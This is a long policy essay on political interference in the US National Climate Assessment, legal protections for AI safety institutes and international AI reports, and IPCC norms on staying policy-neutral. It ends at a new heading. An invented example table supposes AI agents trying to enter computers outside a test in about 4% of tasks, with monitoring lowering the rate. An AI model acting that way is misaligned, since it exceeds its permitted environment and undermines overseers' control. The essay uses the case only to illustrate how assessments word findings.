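The first Trump administration published the fourth edition without any known changes to its findings, but it interfered with the work around the report. In August 2017, it let the charter expire for a 15-member advisory committee that had been working out how cities and businesses could use the assessment.

The administration also published the edition's second volume, on the effects of climate change in the United States, at an unusual time. It released the volume on the afternoon of Friday 23 November 2018, the day after Thanksgiving, when many Americans are shopping or travelling. The authors had expected a December release. If officials hoped that people would miss the report, they failed, because journalists covered the timing as well. President Trump said of the report's economic findings, "I don't believe it." His press secretary,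 Sarah Sanders, complained that the report relied on the most extreme scenario, an argument that officials would use again eight years later.

The administration tried to take over the programme itself only after losing the 2020 election. That November it removed Michael Kuperberg, one of the former leaders who wrote the comment for Climate.us, as executive director and replaced him with David Legates, a geographer who disputed mainstream climate science. Legates lost his White House position in January 2021, after he and a colleague posted essays by climate sceptics under the White House seal without permission. His two months or so in the job were too short to influence the fifth edition, whereas the second Trump administration had almost four years ahead of it in 2025.

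### Taking over the sixth edition

In April 2025 NASA cancelled the contract for the staff who ran the programme's coordinating office. Most of them worked for ICF, a consulting company, so NASA could remove them on its own, without asking Congress.

Later that month the government dismissed NCA6's more than 400 authors by email, telling them that it was re-evaluating the report's scope, according to the Los Angeles Times. The authors had little legal protection. They were volunteers without employment contracts, and the terms of the 2024 call let the government use their work at its discretion, "including the possibility of modification". The Biden administration wrote those terms, which may have seemed harmless while the government and the authors wanted the same thing.

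At the start of July the programme's website went offline, removing the main public copy of all five assessments. NASA first said it would host them, then said it had no legal obligation to do so because the programme had met its duty by presenting the reports to Congress. That is a defensible reading of the 1990 Act, which predates the web and required officials only to submit each assessment to Congress and the president.

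Energy Secretary Chris Wright had already recruited five researchers known for doubting the mainstream view of climate risk to write a separate report, which his department published in July 2025. The Environmental Protection Agency cited it when proposing to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. Two advocacy groups sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires official advisory panels to have a balanced membership and to work in public. Wright dissolved the panel that September. Spring and Waldvogel report in *White House appoints climate science critic to lead key climate program* that a court later ruled that the secretive way he had assembled it was illegal.

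The ruling was about how Wright had set up the panel, so it did not settle the quality of the report, which many climate scientists had called misleading. It may still matter for NCA6, because Eos reports that in December 2025 the administration invited the same group to begin work on the new edition. If a court treated them as an advisory panel again, officials would have to balance its membership and open its meetings. Opponents would rely on a general law about committees, because the 1990 Act sets no conditions for choosing authors.

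The sceptics had their own legal argument. CWG's *Summary of Errors in the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, a draft that appears to come from Wright's panel, claims that NCA5 itself violates the 1990 Act. The draft calls for the government to replace the report with an "objective, science-based" one, and someone asks in a margin comment whether the text should become a proposed regulation.

*The administration has a new climate change office* (Waldman, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the programme had an office again and a new director, Matthew Wielicki. Wielicki, a former geochemist at the University of Alabama, had recently described climate change as an "imaginary problem" on social media. Wright called him "an honest scientist who follows the data wherever it leads". Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist at Texas Tech University, called him unqualified. On 29 June, before the press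 reported his appointment, Wielicki asked his followers on X what they would like to see in NCA6.

In an unsigned statement, the White House accused the programme of having served political agendas and promised to ensure that it "fulfills its legal mandate". Officials who had emptied the office a year earlier now cited the law as a reason to rebuild it.

### The proposal to amend a finished report

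On 25 August 2026, nearly three years after NCA5 was published, Wielicki's office proposed to change how federal agencies may use it. Climate.us' *Climate experts respond to the government’s plan* (2026) explains that the proposal concerns RCP8.5, a scenario of very high greenhouse-gas emissions, and two similar scenarios, SSP5-8.5 and SRES A2. Researchers have since judged emissions that high implausible.

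The officials wrote that such scenarios "are not policy relevant, and should not be used in authoritative federal work products". *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* (Frazin, 2026) quotes a further instruction not to treat them as "expected, likely, baseline, business-as-usual, central, or policy-relevant". An agency that cited a finding based specifically on one of them would have to add a warning. According to *White House Ditches Outdated Climate Nightmares For Real-World Policy* (Olohan), it could not use worst-case projections as the baseline for regulations, funding decisions or infrastructure. Olohan, who writes for the conservative Daily Wire, also describes NCA5 as "retired", but the proposal as worded would still let agencies use findings that rest on other scenarios.

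Wielicki told Olohan that the highest scenarios began as "stress tests for the climate models" and gradually became the future people expected. He said many of NCA5's statements about impacts, perhaps most in some chapters, relied on these scenarios. He added that the scientific community had accepted in April 2026 that these futures were no longer plausible. The proposal also cites a May 2025 executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, in which President Trump told agencies to avoid "highly unlikely or overly precautionary assumptions".

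Robert Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University and a critic of Wielicki, agrees with him on the main scientific point, that nobody should treat RCP8.5 as the expected future. But *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* (Kopp, 2026) points out that NCA5 did not do so. NCA5 labelled RCP8.5 "Very High" and used it alongside several lower scenarios. The officials who drafted the amendment repeatedly called it "high", a label that NCA5 gives to a different scenario with lower emissions.

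Kopp also denies that an "implausible" scenario is therefore "not policy relevant". Engineers who design flood defences and regulators who test banks routinely consider outcomes they don't expect. Wielicki could reply that a stress test needs a warning label, which is part of what he proposed. That would be reasonable if the officials had wanted only labels, but they also wanted to keep the scenarios out of authoritative federal work altogether.

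The government was also selective about which scenarios it proposed to flag. NCA5 includes a "Very Low" scenario, in which emissions fall quickly and people remove carbon dioxide from the air. This scenario is even less likely than the "Very High" one on the projections Kopp uses, but Pacenza and colleagues note that the government proposed no warning about it. If officials had cared only about plausibility, they would have flagged both.

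The objections to the procedure are harder to answer. Carlos Martinez of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that had sued over Wright's panel, told the Los Angeles Times that revising a finished assessment was "unprecedented", particularly without consulting its authors. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Interference on Climate Assessment, Supports Scientists* (2026) lists more complaints from a group of state attorneys general. The government had not identified who wrote or reviewed the amendment, and the attorneys general saw no sign of peer review. The government gave the public 15 days to comment on changes to a report of about 2,000 pages, limited the length of comments, and said it would not reply to any. The attorneys general also suspected that someone had used AI to write the amendment, though their public statement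 contains no evidence for this.

Kopp wanted the government to withdraw the amendment and address the new research on scenarios in NCA6, through the usual review. Wielicki would have lost little by this if his scientific case was as strong as he believed. A panel of climate scientists would probably have agreed with him that RCP8.5 is a poor guide to what to expect, and its judgment would have carried more weight than his.

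The 1990 Act does not forbid the amendment, however, because Congress made no rules for changing an assessment after publication. Kopp appealed to the Information Quality Act, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute had used against the first edition. The attorneys general argued that the changes were "arbitrary and capricious", a standard ground for American courts to strike down official decisions. They said the changes would be unlawful if the government adopted them and agencies relied on them.

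That last condition may be important. In 2002, tobacco companies challenged an official report on second-hand smoke, and a federal appeals court refused to review it because the report had no legal effect of its own. By the same reasoning, a court might not hear a challenge to the amendment until an agency had used it, for example to justify building a lower sea wall.

The government received about 100 comments before the deadline on 9 September. They included support from the CO2 Coalition, a group that promotes the benefits of carbon dioxide, whose chief executive called the correction "long overdue". When the comment period closed, the government had not said when it would decide.

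### A legal duty without protected authors

The National Nature Assessment, which no law required, helps show how much the 1990 Act achieved. In 2022 President Biden ordered the same programme to produce this report on the condition of American land, water and wildlife. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order, and the programme reportedly stopped work on the report within weeks, although a first draft was nearly finished. In mid-2025 the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the government would revive the assessment.

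The government also stopped work on the climate assessment that spring, but later rebuilt the office and looked for new authors. It may have had reasons besides the law, including the chance to publish a sceptical report under an official title. Still, the law is the most obvious difference between the two cases, and the White House cited it. The Act therefore did much more to keep a report going than to protect the integrity of its content.

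That combination can serve opponents of an assessment better than having no assessment at all. The nature assessment's dismissed authors could publish their work elsewhere without a competing government version, but the government may soon issue its own NCA6 to compete with the work of the climate assessment's authors. It would have the same name and legal status as the five earlier assessments, and many readers, including judges and local planners, will not know that the authors have changed.

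The climate law's defenders can fairly reply that Congress could still hold hearings, refuse to fund a sceptical edition or write stricter rules. A future president could also order a new assessment under the same Act. Without a law, supporters would have to create the programme again, perhaps with a Congress that didn't want one.

### The legal position of the AI institutes

The American and British AI institutes are more like the nature assessment than the climate one, because neither has a statute of its own. The US Department of Commerce created the American institute in November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The institute survived when President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, because the department could keep running it under its general powers. The department could also rename the institute, change its duties and leave it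 without a permanent director.

Congress came close to giving the institute a legal basis in 2024. In July the Senate commerce committee approved the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, a bipartisan bill that would have established the institute in law. In September the House science committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have given the same work to a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability". Its sponsors had left "safety" out of the name before President Trump's election. More than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits urged Congress to pass a law before the end of the year. Neither bill reached a floor vote, and both lapsed in January 2025.

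Those bills mainly covered testing and voluntary standards. They might have made the institute harder to close, but a commerce secretary could still have appointed its leaders and decided what it published. Judging by the climate programme, that would have left the most valuable part of the institute's work unprotected.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much stronger measure in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to a testing programme at the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those who deployed a model without complying. The department's laboratories have the computers and the experience of classified work that such testing needs. But the department's secretary assembled the climate panel illegally, so an AI body housed there may also be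 exposed to political interference.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and ministers can reorganise it without asking Parliament. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he would legislate within a year to make it an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. He also planned to make AI companies' voluntary testing agreements binding, but no bill for either change appeared within the year.

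Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, has proposed a bill to create a separate AI Authority. The authority would mainly coordinate regulators, but it would also monitor risks from AI across the economy, which is closer to an assessor's job. The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the general election, and Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025. Bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's support.

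### Clauses for an AI assessment law

Each clause below would close a gap that officials or opponents used in the climate case. All of them have costs.

| Clause | What happened without it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| A body outside government chooses the authors, and only misconduct justifies dismissal | Officials dismissed over 400 authors by email | Nobody elected the outside body, and it may depend on public money |
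| The law itself requires independent review and written replies | Officials proposed an amendment with no visible peer review | Review takes months, and AI changes quickly |
| A fixed deadline, with named groups entitled to sue | Governments missed several deadlines and faced one lawsuit over them | A hostile government can meet it with a poor report |
| Permanent public copies, held by a library or other independent body | The programme's website went offline | Some findings about AI could help attackers |
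| Changes only through the original authors or an equal review | Officials drafted changes to NCA5 without its authors | Mistakes stay in place for longer |
| Authors may remove their names from altered text | Volunteers had accepted "the possibility of modification" | One author could use the threat to win an argument |
| Several years' money in the assessment's own account | NASA cancelled a contract and emptied the office | Opponents can find and cut a single budget line more easily |

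The last objection is stronger than it may look. In 2011 the House of Representatives could vote to end American payments to the IPCC because those payments were easy to identify. The climate programme's research money is hard for Congress to cut because it is spread across many agencies. The coordinating office was the weak point, so it would make sense to protect that office's money and leave the rest spread across the agencies.

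The clause on authors matters most and is the hardest to write. The Supreme Court has strengthened the president's power to dismiss officials in recent years, so a court might strike down a clause protecting authors from dismissal. Congress could avoid this problem by contracting the National Academies, a private organisation, to write the assessment. But an administration can cancel contracts, as NASA did, and the Academies depend on the government for much of their income. Congress could also share the appointments with the executive branch, as it did when it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Congressional leaders and committees chose 12 of the 15 members, and two cabinet secretaries chose the rest. The commission started under one president and finished its report under another in 2021. However, it never faced a government that wanted it to fail,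 and its members included executives of large technology companies, which would invite accusations of regulatory capture today.

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 deals with authorship more simply. It requires ministers to present an assessment of climate risks to Parliament every five years, and it requires the independent Climate Change Committee to advise them beforehand and publish that advice. Ministers must take the advice into account, but they can disagree with it in their assessment. The UK government and the three devolved governments appoint the committee together, so no single minister can choose all its members.

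This arrangement would suit AI risk assessments better than a ban on political interference, which courts would struggle to enforce. A government that disliked the experts' findings could say so in a report under its own name, and readers could compare the two. If Congress had divided the work this way in 1990, Wielicki could have published his objections to RCP8.5 without touching NCA5. The experts would still need protected funding and the right to publish without permission.

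A law of this kind would also need to give assessors a right to see AI companies' test results. Climate assessors never had to ask for such a right because they work mostly from published studies and public measurements, whereas much of the evidence about the newest AI models belongs to the companies that make them. Without access to it, even fully independent assessors could have little to work from. But companies would resist giving up commercial secrets, and legislators may see compulsory disclosure as the start of regulation, which would make the bill harder to pass.

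Legislators can repeal even a well-written statute. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the leader of Britain's Conservative Party, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which nearly all of her party's MPs had supported in 2008. Repeal would need only a simple majority in Parliament. It is harder in the United States, where most bills need 60 of 100 Senate votes, and the second Trump administration has worked around the 1990 Act instead of asking Congress to abolish it.

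The International AI Safety Report has no comparable legal mandate, and no single government can publish a rival edition under its title as easily as Washington can with NCA6. It is more vulnerable through the half of its secretariat that sits inside the UK's AI Security Institute. If Parliament legislates for that institute, the law could require it to support the report for a fixed number of years, with no say over the report's authors or text. This would protect the report without giving ministers a new way to take it over.

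## Drawing the line between evidence and recommendation

Britain's Climate Change Committee publicly advises ministers, who can disagree with it in print. Most climate assessors give no such advice. IPCC authors describe what would follow from different policies and leave the choice to governments, a rule they call "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". In theory, this lets people who want opposite policies use the same report. Both international AI assessments have adopted versions of the rule, although it has not kept the IPCC out of politics.

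### Where the rule came from and how it works on the page

In its first two years, governments used the IPCC to discuss both climate science and what to do about it. Many developing countries distrusted this arrangement because most participants came from rich countries. In December 1990, the UN General Assembly gave the job of drafting a climate treaty to a separate negotiating committee, and the IPCC increasingly described itself as a scientific body.

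Under the IPCC's principles, its reports "should be neutral with respect to policy", but authors may still deal objectively with facts that bear on particular policies. For example, they can assess how a carbon tax affects emissions, prices and jobs, but they can't tell a government to adopt one. The IPCC (2010) used the better-known phrase, policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, in a statement in February 2010, a few weeks after it had admitted its error about Himalayan glaciers.

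To see where the line between evidence and recommendation falls, suppose researchers ran AI agents through many long tasks, with and without software that monitors what the agents do.

| Form | Invented text |
|---|---|
| Finding | "Agents tried to enter computers outside the test in about 4% of tasks. With monitoring, the rate was about 1%." |
| Conditional statement | "If governments required monitoring, attempts would probably fall by about three-quarters and agents would cost about 10% more to run. If governments left the decision to companies, costs would rise less, but unmonitored agents would continue at the present rate." |
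| Recommendation | "Governments should require companies to monitor their agents." |

The IPCC's rule allows the first two and forbids the third. To get from the conditional statement to the recommendation, someone has to decide that fewer break-ins are worth a 10% higher cost, and an expert on AI agents has no special authority to decide that for everyone else.

Writers can also cross the line without using the word "should". "Only 10%" implies 10% is low, and "an unacceptable 4%" implies somebody has set a limit. A conditional statement can have the same effect if it covers just one option. "To reach 1%, governments would have to require monitoring" may be accurate, but readers who see no other option will probably assume 1% is the goal.

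*Science for transformative change* (2024) found that all 18 current or recent IPCC experts interviewed drew a clear boundary between science and policy, although none defined either term. The researchers had contacted about 60 people, and only three participants came from the Global South. This gap matters because the IPCC's best-known dispute over the boundary was largely between rich and developing countries.

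### Berlin, April 2014

That dispute took place at the session to approve the summary of the IPCC's volume on limiting emissions. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), delegates argued about neutrality from the introduction onwards. Saudi Arabia, backed by China, wanted the text to state that the report did not recommend particular goals. Switzerland thought this was unnecessary because IPCC reports never recommend goals. The delegates agreed to state that the report assesses options but "does not recommend any particular option".

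The worst argument was about how to group countries. The authors had sorted them into the World Bank's four income groups and drawn figures showing how each group's emissions had changed. They pointed out that other researchers often grouped countries by income, and that income predicted emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed. The results were awkward for some governments because emissions from industrialised countries had begun to flatten, while those from upper-middle-income countries, including China, had risen quickly.

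Governments were due to agree a new climate treaty in Paris the following year. The existing treaty, from 1992, put heavier duties on a fixed list of developed countries, and the new figures could be read as an argument for replacing that list. Bolivia's chief delegate worried that rich countries would use the figures to shift the burden onto others.

A side meeting discussed the figures over three days. Some objections were scientific. For example, grouping countries by income leaves out past emissions, and using their income in a single year can bias the results. A poor country that industrialised quickly would be in a higher group by 2010, so that group's emissions would show steep growth partly because of how the authors had sorted the countries. The authors reasonably replied that simply dividing countries into developed and developing instead would hide the poorest ones, whose emissions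 remained low.

Delegates who supported the figures offered a footnote explaining that the groups had no meaning outside the report. The authors then offered to remove the word "income" from nearly the whole section. On the Friday evening, Ottmar Edenhofer, a German economist who co-chaired the session, reported that there was still no consensus, and the delegates agreed to delete every figure in the section that used income groups, along with one that grouped countries by region. They then cut two related paragraphs and part of another. Several governments wanted at least to tell readers which chapters contained the missing material, but China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt and others refused.

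John Broome, a philosopher and one of the report's authors, wrote that a coalition led by Saudi Arabia had insisted on the deletions, according to Climate Home News' *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report*. The figures remained available in the full report and its technical summary.

Opponents of the figures had argued that the IPCC "should focus on science, not politics", using the neutrality rule as a reason to remove evidence. They had a point, because negotiators probably would have quoted the figures. But that standard would require authors to leave out any finding that affects a negotiation, and a summary without such findings would be of little use to policymakers.

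Another dispute at the same session ended better. The draft stated that scenarios likely to keep warming below 2°C involved cutting global emissions by 40–70% between 2010 and 2050. Several developing countries called the numbers prescriptive and wanted them removed, while developed countries called them descriptive. The authors added the corresponding cuts for two less strict limits on greenhouse gases, and the 40–70% range stayed in. The additions presented what had resembled a target as one of several options, each shown with its consequences.

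AI assessors could use the same method whenever a number might be read as a demand. The method would not have settled the argument over income groups as easily, because the governments that objected wanted the comparison left out of the summary altogether.

### The authors disagree in *Science*

Within days of the Berlin session, Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and one of the report's lead authors, complained on his blog that governments had insisted on changes for "purely political" reasons. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock, 2014) summarises three articles that people who had worked on the report published in the journal *Science* that July.

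David Victor, a political scientist at the University of California, and two colleagues were the most critical. They objected that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed on after years of review. But Victor did not think the IPCC could solve the problem by keeping to uncontroversial science, because he thought the panel's conclusions could not be separated from policy.

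Navroz Dubash of the Centre for Policy Research in Delhi and two co-authors defended government approval of the summary in *Political implications of data presentation*. They argued that shielding the summary from governments would probably make it less relevant to policy. They wrote that approval gives governments some ownership of the text and sets the IPCC apart from "any number of technical reports".

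Edenhofer and his colleague Jan Minx wanted a clearer division of work, with scientists as mapmakers who chart the routes to different climate goals and politicians as navigators who choose a route. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), Edenhofer rejected the charge that governments had written the summary, but he regretted losing material on how past climate policies had performed. He thought the IPCC's main difficulty was "the entanglements of facts and values" more than its procedures.

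The later deadlock over publication dates confirmed that Victor was right about the power of a small minority. Dubash's case depends on the value of government ownership, which the IPCC's history suggests declines after an election. All three papers accept that how data are presented can have political consequences even when every number is correct.

### Values in categories, thresholds and scenarios

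Philosophers have a more basic objection to the neutrality rule. They argue that nobody can write a useful assessment without making value judgements. The Berlin authors had to group countries somehow, and each grouping made some governments look more responsible than others. Thresholds raise the same problem, because an assessor who calls an AI model's help with a biological weapon "significant" has decided how much extra danger deserves attention.

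Values also affect how much evidence a scientist wants before accepting a claim. If a false alarm would do little harm and a missed danger could kill thousands, it makes sense to warn on weaker evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner made this argument in 1953, and Heather Douglas later developed it. In 1956 Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists can avoid the problem by reporting how probable a claim is and letting others decide whether to act on it. The IPCC follows Jeffrey's advice to some extent by attaching levels of confidence and likelihood to its findings, but it still has to decide which findings to report, and Jeffrey's reply does not help with that.

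In *Cartography of policy paths*, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) criticise a popular way of dividing the work, which they call the "decisionist" model. Politicians choose a goal, such as limiting warming to 2°C, and researchers work out how to reach it without making value judgements. This assumes that politicians can settle the goal before anyone has studied the means. If the cheapest way to stay below 2°C required enormous plantations of energy crops, which raised food prices and destroyed wildlife habitat, a government that learned this might reasonably want a different goal.

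They also reject the "technocratic" model, in which experts choose both the goal and the means. Instead, they propose that assessors work with the people affected to lay out several routes, with the costs, benefits and side effects of each, so that governments can revise their goals as well as their methods. Value judgements would remain, but readers could see which conclusions depend on them.

The American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. had offered a similar answer in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. An "issue advocate" tries to narrow the choice to one preferred policy, whereas an "honest broker" sets out the whole range of options and lets others choose. Pielke was mainly concerned about "stealth" advocates, who claim to speak only for science while promoting a policy. He still thinks the IPCC's legitimacy rests on its mandate to "call things straight", as he puts it in *To Assess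 or to Advocate*.

An honest broker can't describe every option, though, so somebody has to choose which ones to include. Mapmakers have the same difficulty, because they depend on what others have surveyed. The 2014 report drew on about 900 scenarios for cutting emissions, but almost none covered the strictest limits. When Saint Lucia, a small island state, and others asked about these limits, they were told that only two studies had covered such low levels, and that their models were too different to include in the database. Island states had campaigned for years to limit warming to 1.5°C, but the report had very little on how to do it because few researchers had studied the question.

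Including an option in an assessment can also make it seem more credible than it is. Many scenarios in the 2014 report relied on growing crops, burning them for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground, a technology that hardly existed at the time. The report presented it as a possibility and warned of its risks. Critics complained that it made the 2°C goal look easier to reach than it was, and the technology later appeared in national plans.

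These objections are good reasons for assessors to explain their choices, but they don't show that the line between evidence and recommendation is useless. An estimate of "about 4% of tasks" is still very different from "governments should require monitoring", even if someone's values influenced the decision to count break-ins. A sensible test is whether a reader with different values could use the same page to argue for a different policy. The 40–70% paragraph passed this test once the authors added the alternatives.

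### Does neutrality protect an assessment?

Many scientists avoid recommending policies for fear of losing the public's trust. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* describes how John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this on 1,235 American adults in the summer of 2014. Each participant read a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of several versions of a Facebook post by him. Some versions described a finding or discussed the options. Others called for action in general, for limits on emissions from coal power plants, or for more nuclear power plants. Only the call for nuclear power lowered his credibility.

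The researchers concluded that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate, but presented this as the start of a more evidence-based discussion. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, said nobody should mistake it for a "green light" to say anything without thinking about the consequences. The participants had read a single post by a stranger, so the study did not test how people respond to a scientist who advocates for years and whose opponents quote the least careful sentence.

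*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up experiment, compared the credibility of scientists who only gave information with that of scientists who backed a controversial or an uncontroversial solution. It covered flu, marijuana, climate change and severe weather. Advocacy raised credibility in some cases and lowered it in one, so the effect seems to depend on both the topic and the proposal.

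Surveys suggest that many people want scientists to get involved in policy. In 2021 Viktoria Cologna and colleagues found majority support for advocacy by climate researchers among German citizens, American citizens and climate scientists. A larger survey that Cologna helped lead, published in 2025, covered nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries. About half wanted scientists to be more involved in making policy, and only 23% thought scientists should not advocate specific policies. But people who support advocacy in principle may still distrust a scientist who argues for a policy they oppose.

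Experiments have found clearer losses of trust when journals or academics take sides in party politics. After the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, Floyd Zhang showed some of about 4,000 Americans a message about the endorsement. Trump supporters who saw it trusted *Nature* much less and asked for fewer of its articles on Covid-19, while Biden supporters hardly changed their opinion. In a 2024 study, Eleonora Alabrese and colleagues asked about 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included political posts. They rated neutral academics the most credible and gave lower ratings as the posts became more strongly partisan on either side.

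| Study | Sample | What the researchers varied or asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotcher, 2017 | 1,235 US adults | One scientist's Facebook post | Credibility fell only for backing nuclear power |
| Cologna, 2021 | German and US citizens; climate scientists | Views on advocacy | Majority support in all three groups |
| Zhang, 2023 | About 4,000 US adults | News of a journal's endorsement of Biden | Large loss of trust among Trump supporters |
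| Alabrese, 2024 | About 1,700 US adults | Political posts by academics | Neutral academics rated most credible |
| Cologna, 2025 | Nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries | Views on scientists' role in policy | 23% opposed advocacy of specific policies |

The results can be reconciled, because people tolerate advocacy for things they don't much mind and punish it when it puts the speaker on the other side of a political fight. Zhang's experiment comes closest to an assessment's situation, because it tested an institution that readers of both parties rely on. It suggests that an assessment should be more cautious about advocacy than its individual authors need to be. But none of these studies tested ministers or officials, whose support an assessment needs most.

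Neutrality has not prevented attacks. Ben Santer's chapter recommended no policy, yet in 1996 an industry lobby accused him of "scientific cleansing". Critics also disagree about the direction of the supposed bias. Some accuse governments of weakening IPCC summaries, while a recent preprint claims that the summaries are more extreme than the underlying chapters. In *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science*, Pielke considered the preprint potentially very significant but called its findings preliminary because the data were not yet available.

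Neutrality makes an assessment easier to defend after an attack. When the Bush White House asked the National Academy of Sciences in 2001 to check the IPCC's work, the Academy could compare the IPCC's findings with the published research. No committee of scientists could have checked in the same way whether rich countries ought to cut their emissions first.

Britain's Climate Change Committee shows that an expert body can recommend policies and survive. But the committee has a legal duty to give advice, and making recommendations would be riskier for an AI assessment without a legal mandate.

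### The neutrality clauses in the AI reports

Bengio and colleagues state that the International AI Safety Report makes no "specific policy recommendations" and endorses no particular approach to regulation. The UN General Assembly similarly instructed its AI panel to produce an annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

The International AI Safety Report mostly keeps its promise. It devotes about 50 pages to ways to manage risk, including safeguards and companies' safety plans, without telling governments which to require. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Supporters and opponents of regulation could both quote that passage, so it passes the test of being useful to readers with different values.

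Other parts of the publication are less neutral. Ministers from Britain and India contributed forewords, and the Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used his to call for fair access to computing power and data. The writers also made a value judgement when they narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, all of which the previous edition had covered. They rightly explained the decision and pointed readers to the UN panel for these subjects, but readers most concerned about discrimination will still find less in the new edition.

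Governments can turn a neutral finding into advice. On its web page about the report, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources repeats that the report makes no specific recommendations. The page then describes how uncertain AI's progress is and adds that this highlights "a further need" for developers, researchers and policymakers to adopt appropriate risk management. A government is entitled to draw that conclusion, but a hostile reader may blame the assessors for it. It helps if the assessors can point to narrower wording in the report itself.

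The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. This is close to a recommendation, because "cannot keep pace" implies a standard of adequate protection that a reader who thinks today's risks are small may not share. But the panel doesn't tell governments whether to improve safeguards, slow down development or accept more risk. The panel would be easier to defend if it said which safeguards had fallen behind and by what measure.

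### When the chair also campaigns

Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist Maria Ressa. He also campaigns in his own name. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer kinds of AI.

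In 2009 the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, was asked about a campaign to limit carbon dioxide to 350 parts per million. He replied that he could not take a position as chair, but that he fully supported the goal as a human being. The InterAcademy Council reviewed the IPCC the following year. It noted criticism of leaders who seemed to advocate particular policies and warned that this could only hurt the panel's credibility. The panel's member governments adopted a communications strategy in 2012.

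Pachauri's distinction is honest, but it is hard to maintain in public because a journalist will introduce him as the chair either way. Bengio's team makes a similar distinction. According to its report's disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the chair's views, but the chair has "ultimate responsibility" for it. Both statements can be true, but someone who already suspects bias will notice only the second.

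There are good arguments for letting a chair campaign. Bengio is one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and his reputation helps recruit authors and get ministers' attention. If he believes that AI could cause a catastrophe, it would be odd to expect him to keep quiet for years. His views are also public, so reviewers know what to look for. A chair who held the same views but never voiced them would be closer to Pielke's stealth advocate.

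The experiments suggest that it matters what a scientist campaigns for. Most American voters in both parties support rules on AI safety, so a chair who called for better testing would probably lose little credibility. Calling for a ban on superintelligence is more like Dave Wilson's call for nuclear power plants, and it contradicts the policy of a US administration that has promised not to slow AI down. The damage could also spread, because the same man leads both international assessments and an official could use a single quotation from him to dismiss both.

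A chair could agree not to sign petitions on AI policy during a term of office, as judges and central bankers stay out of party politics. This would be the safest rule, but it might deter the most prominent candidates. An option less likely to deter them is to appoint a co-chair who is known to disagree with the chair about the largest risks, and to make both responsible for the text. Disputes over wording could also be settled by someone who is named in the report and is not campaigning on the same question.

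### Definitions that leave people out

Critics can also object to what a neutral text omits. The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) made this charge against the UN panel in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, two weeks after the panel published its preliminary report. Salvaggio compares official definitions of AI since 2019. That year the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives". In 2023 it changed this phrase to "explicit or implicit objectives". The UN panel's definition describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither objectives nor the people who set them.

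Salvaggio argues that this wording makes AI look like something that arrives by itself, so policymakers ask what a system might do and forget to ask who built it that way. He expects other governments to copy the definition into their own policies. He also blames Bengio's concern with existential risk, which he thinks rests on treating AI systems as people.

The last part of his argument is weak. The OECD removed "human-defined" before the UN panel existed, and 40 experts with very different interests agreed on the panel's text. There is also a technical reason for the change, since an AI model can pick up goals in training that nobody wrote down. A definition limited to objectives people chose might leave out the systems that most need attention. Salvaggio himself quotes a later passage of the UN report in which the panel identifies "design and deployment decisions" as the main drivers of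 harm.

Salvaggio's broader point is sound, and the Berlin session supports it. Governments fought for three days over income groups because the groups affected who looked responsible for rising emissions. AI assessors make similar choices. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which directs attention to criminals, machines and society. Sorting the same incidents by the company that built the model would direct attention to developers instead. Neither arrangement is wrong, and an assessor could print both. The UN panel could deal with most of Salvaggio's complaint by adding to its definition a sentence about the people who design, train and deploy these systems.

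## Stating severe risks without understating or overstating them

Assessors who make no recommendations still have to decide how strongly to describe a danger. If they understate it, governments may prepare too little, and if they exaggerate it, opponents can quote the mistake for years. Some climate scientists think their colleagues repeatedly understate risks because they are so afraid of exaggerating them. Anyone can test this claim by comparing climate projections, the oldest of which date from around 1970, with later measurements.

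### The case that assessors are too cautious

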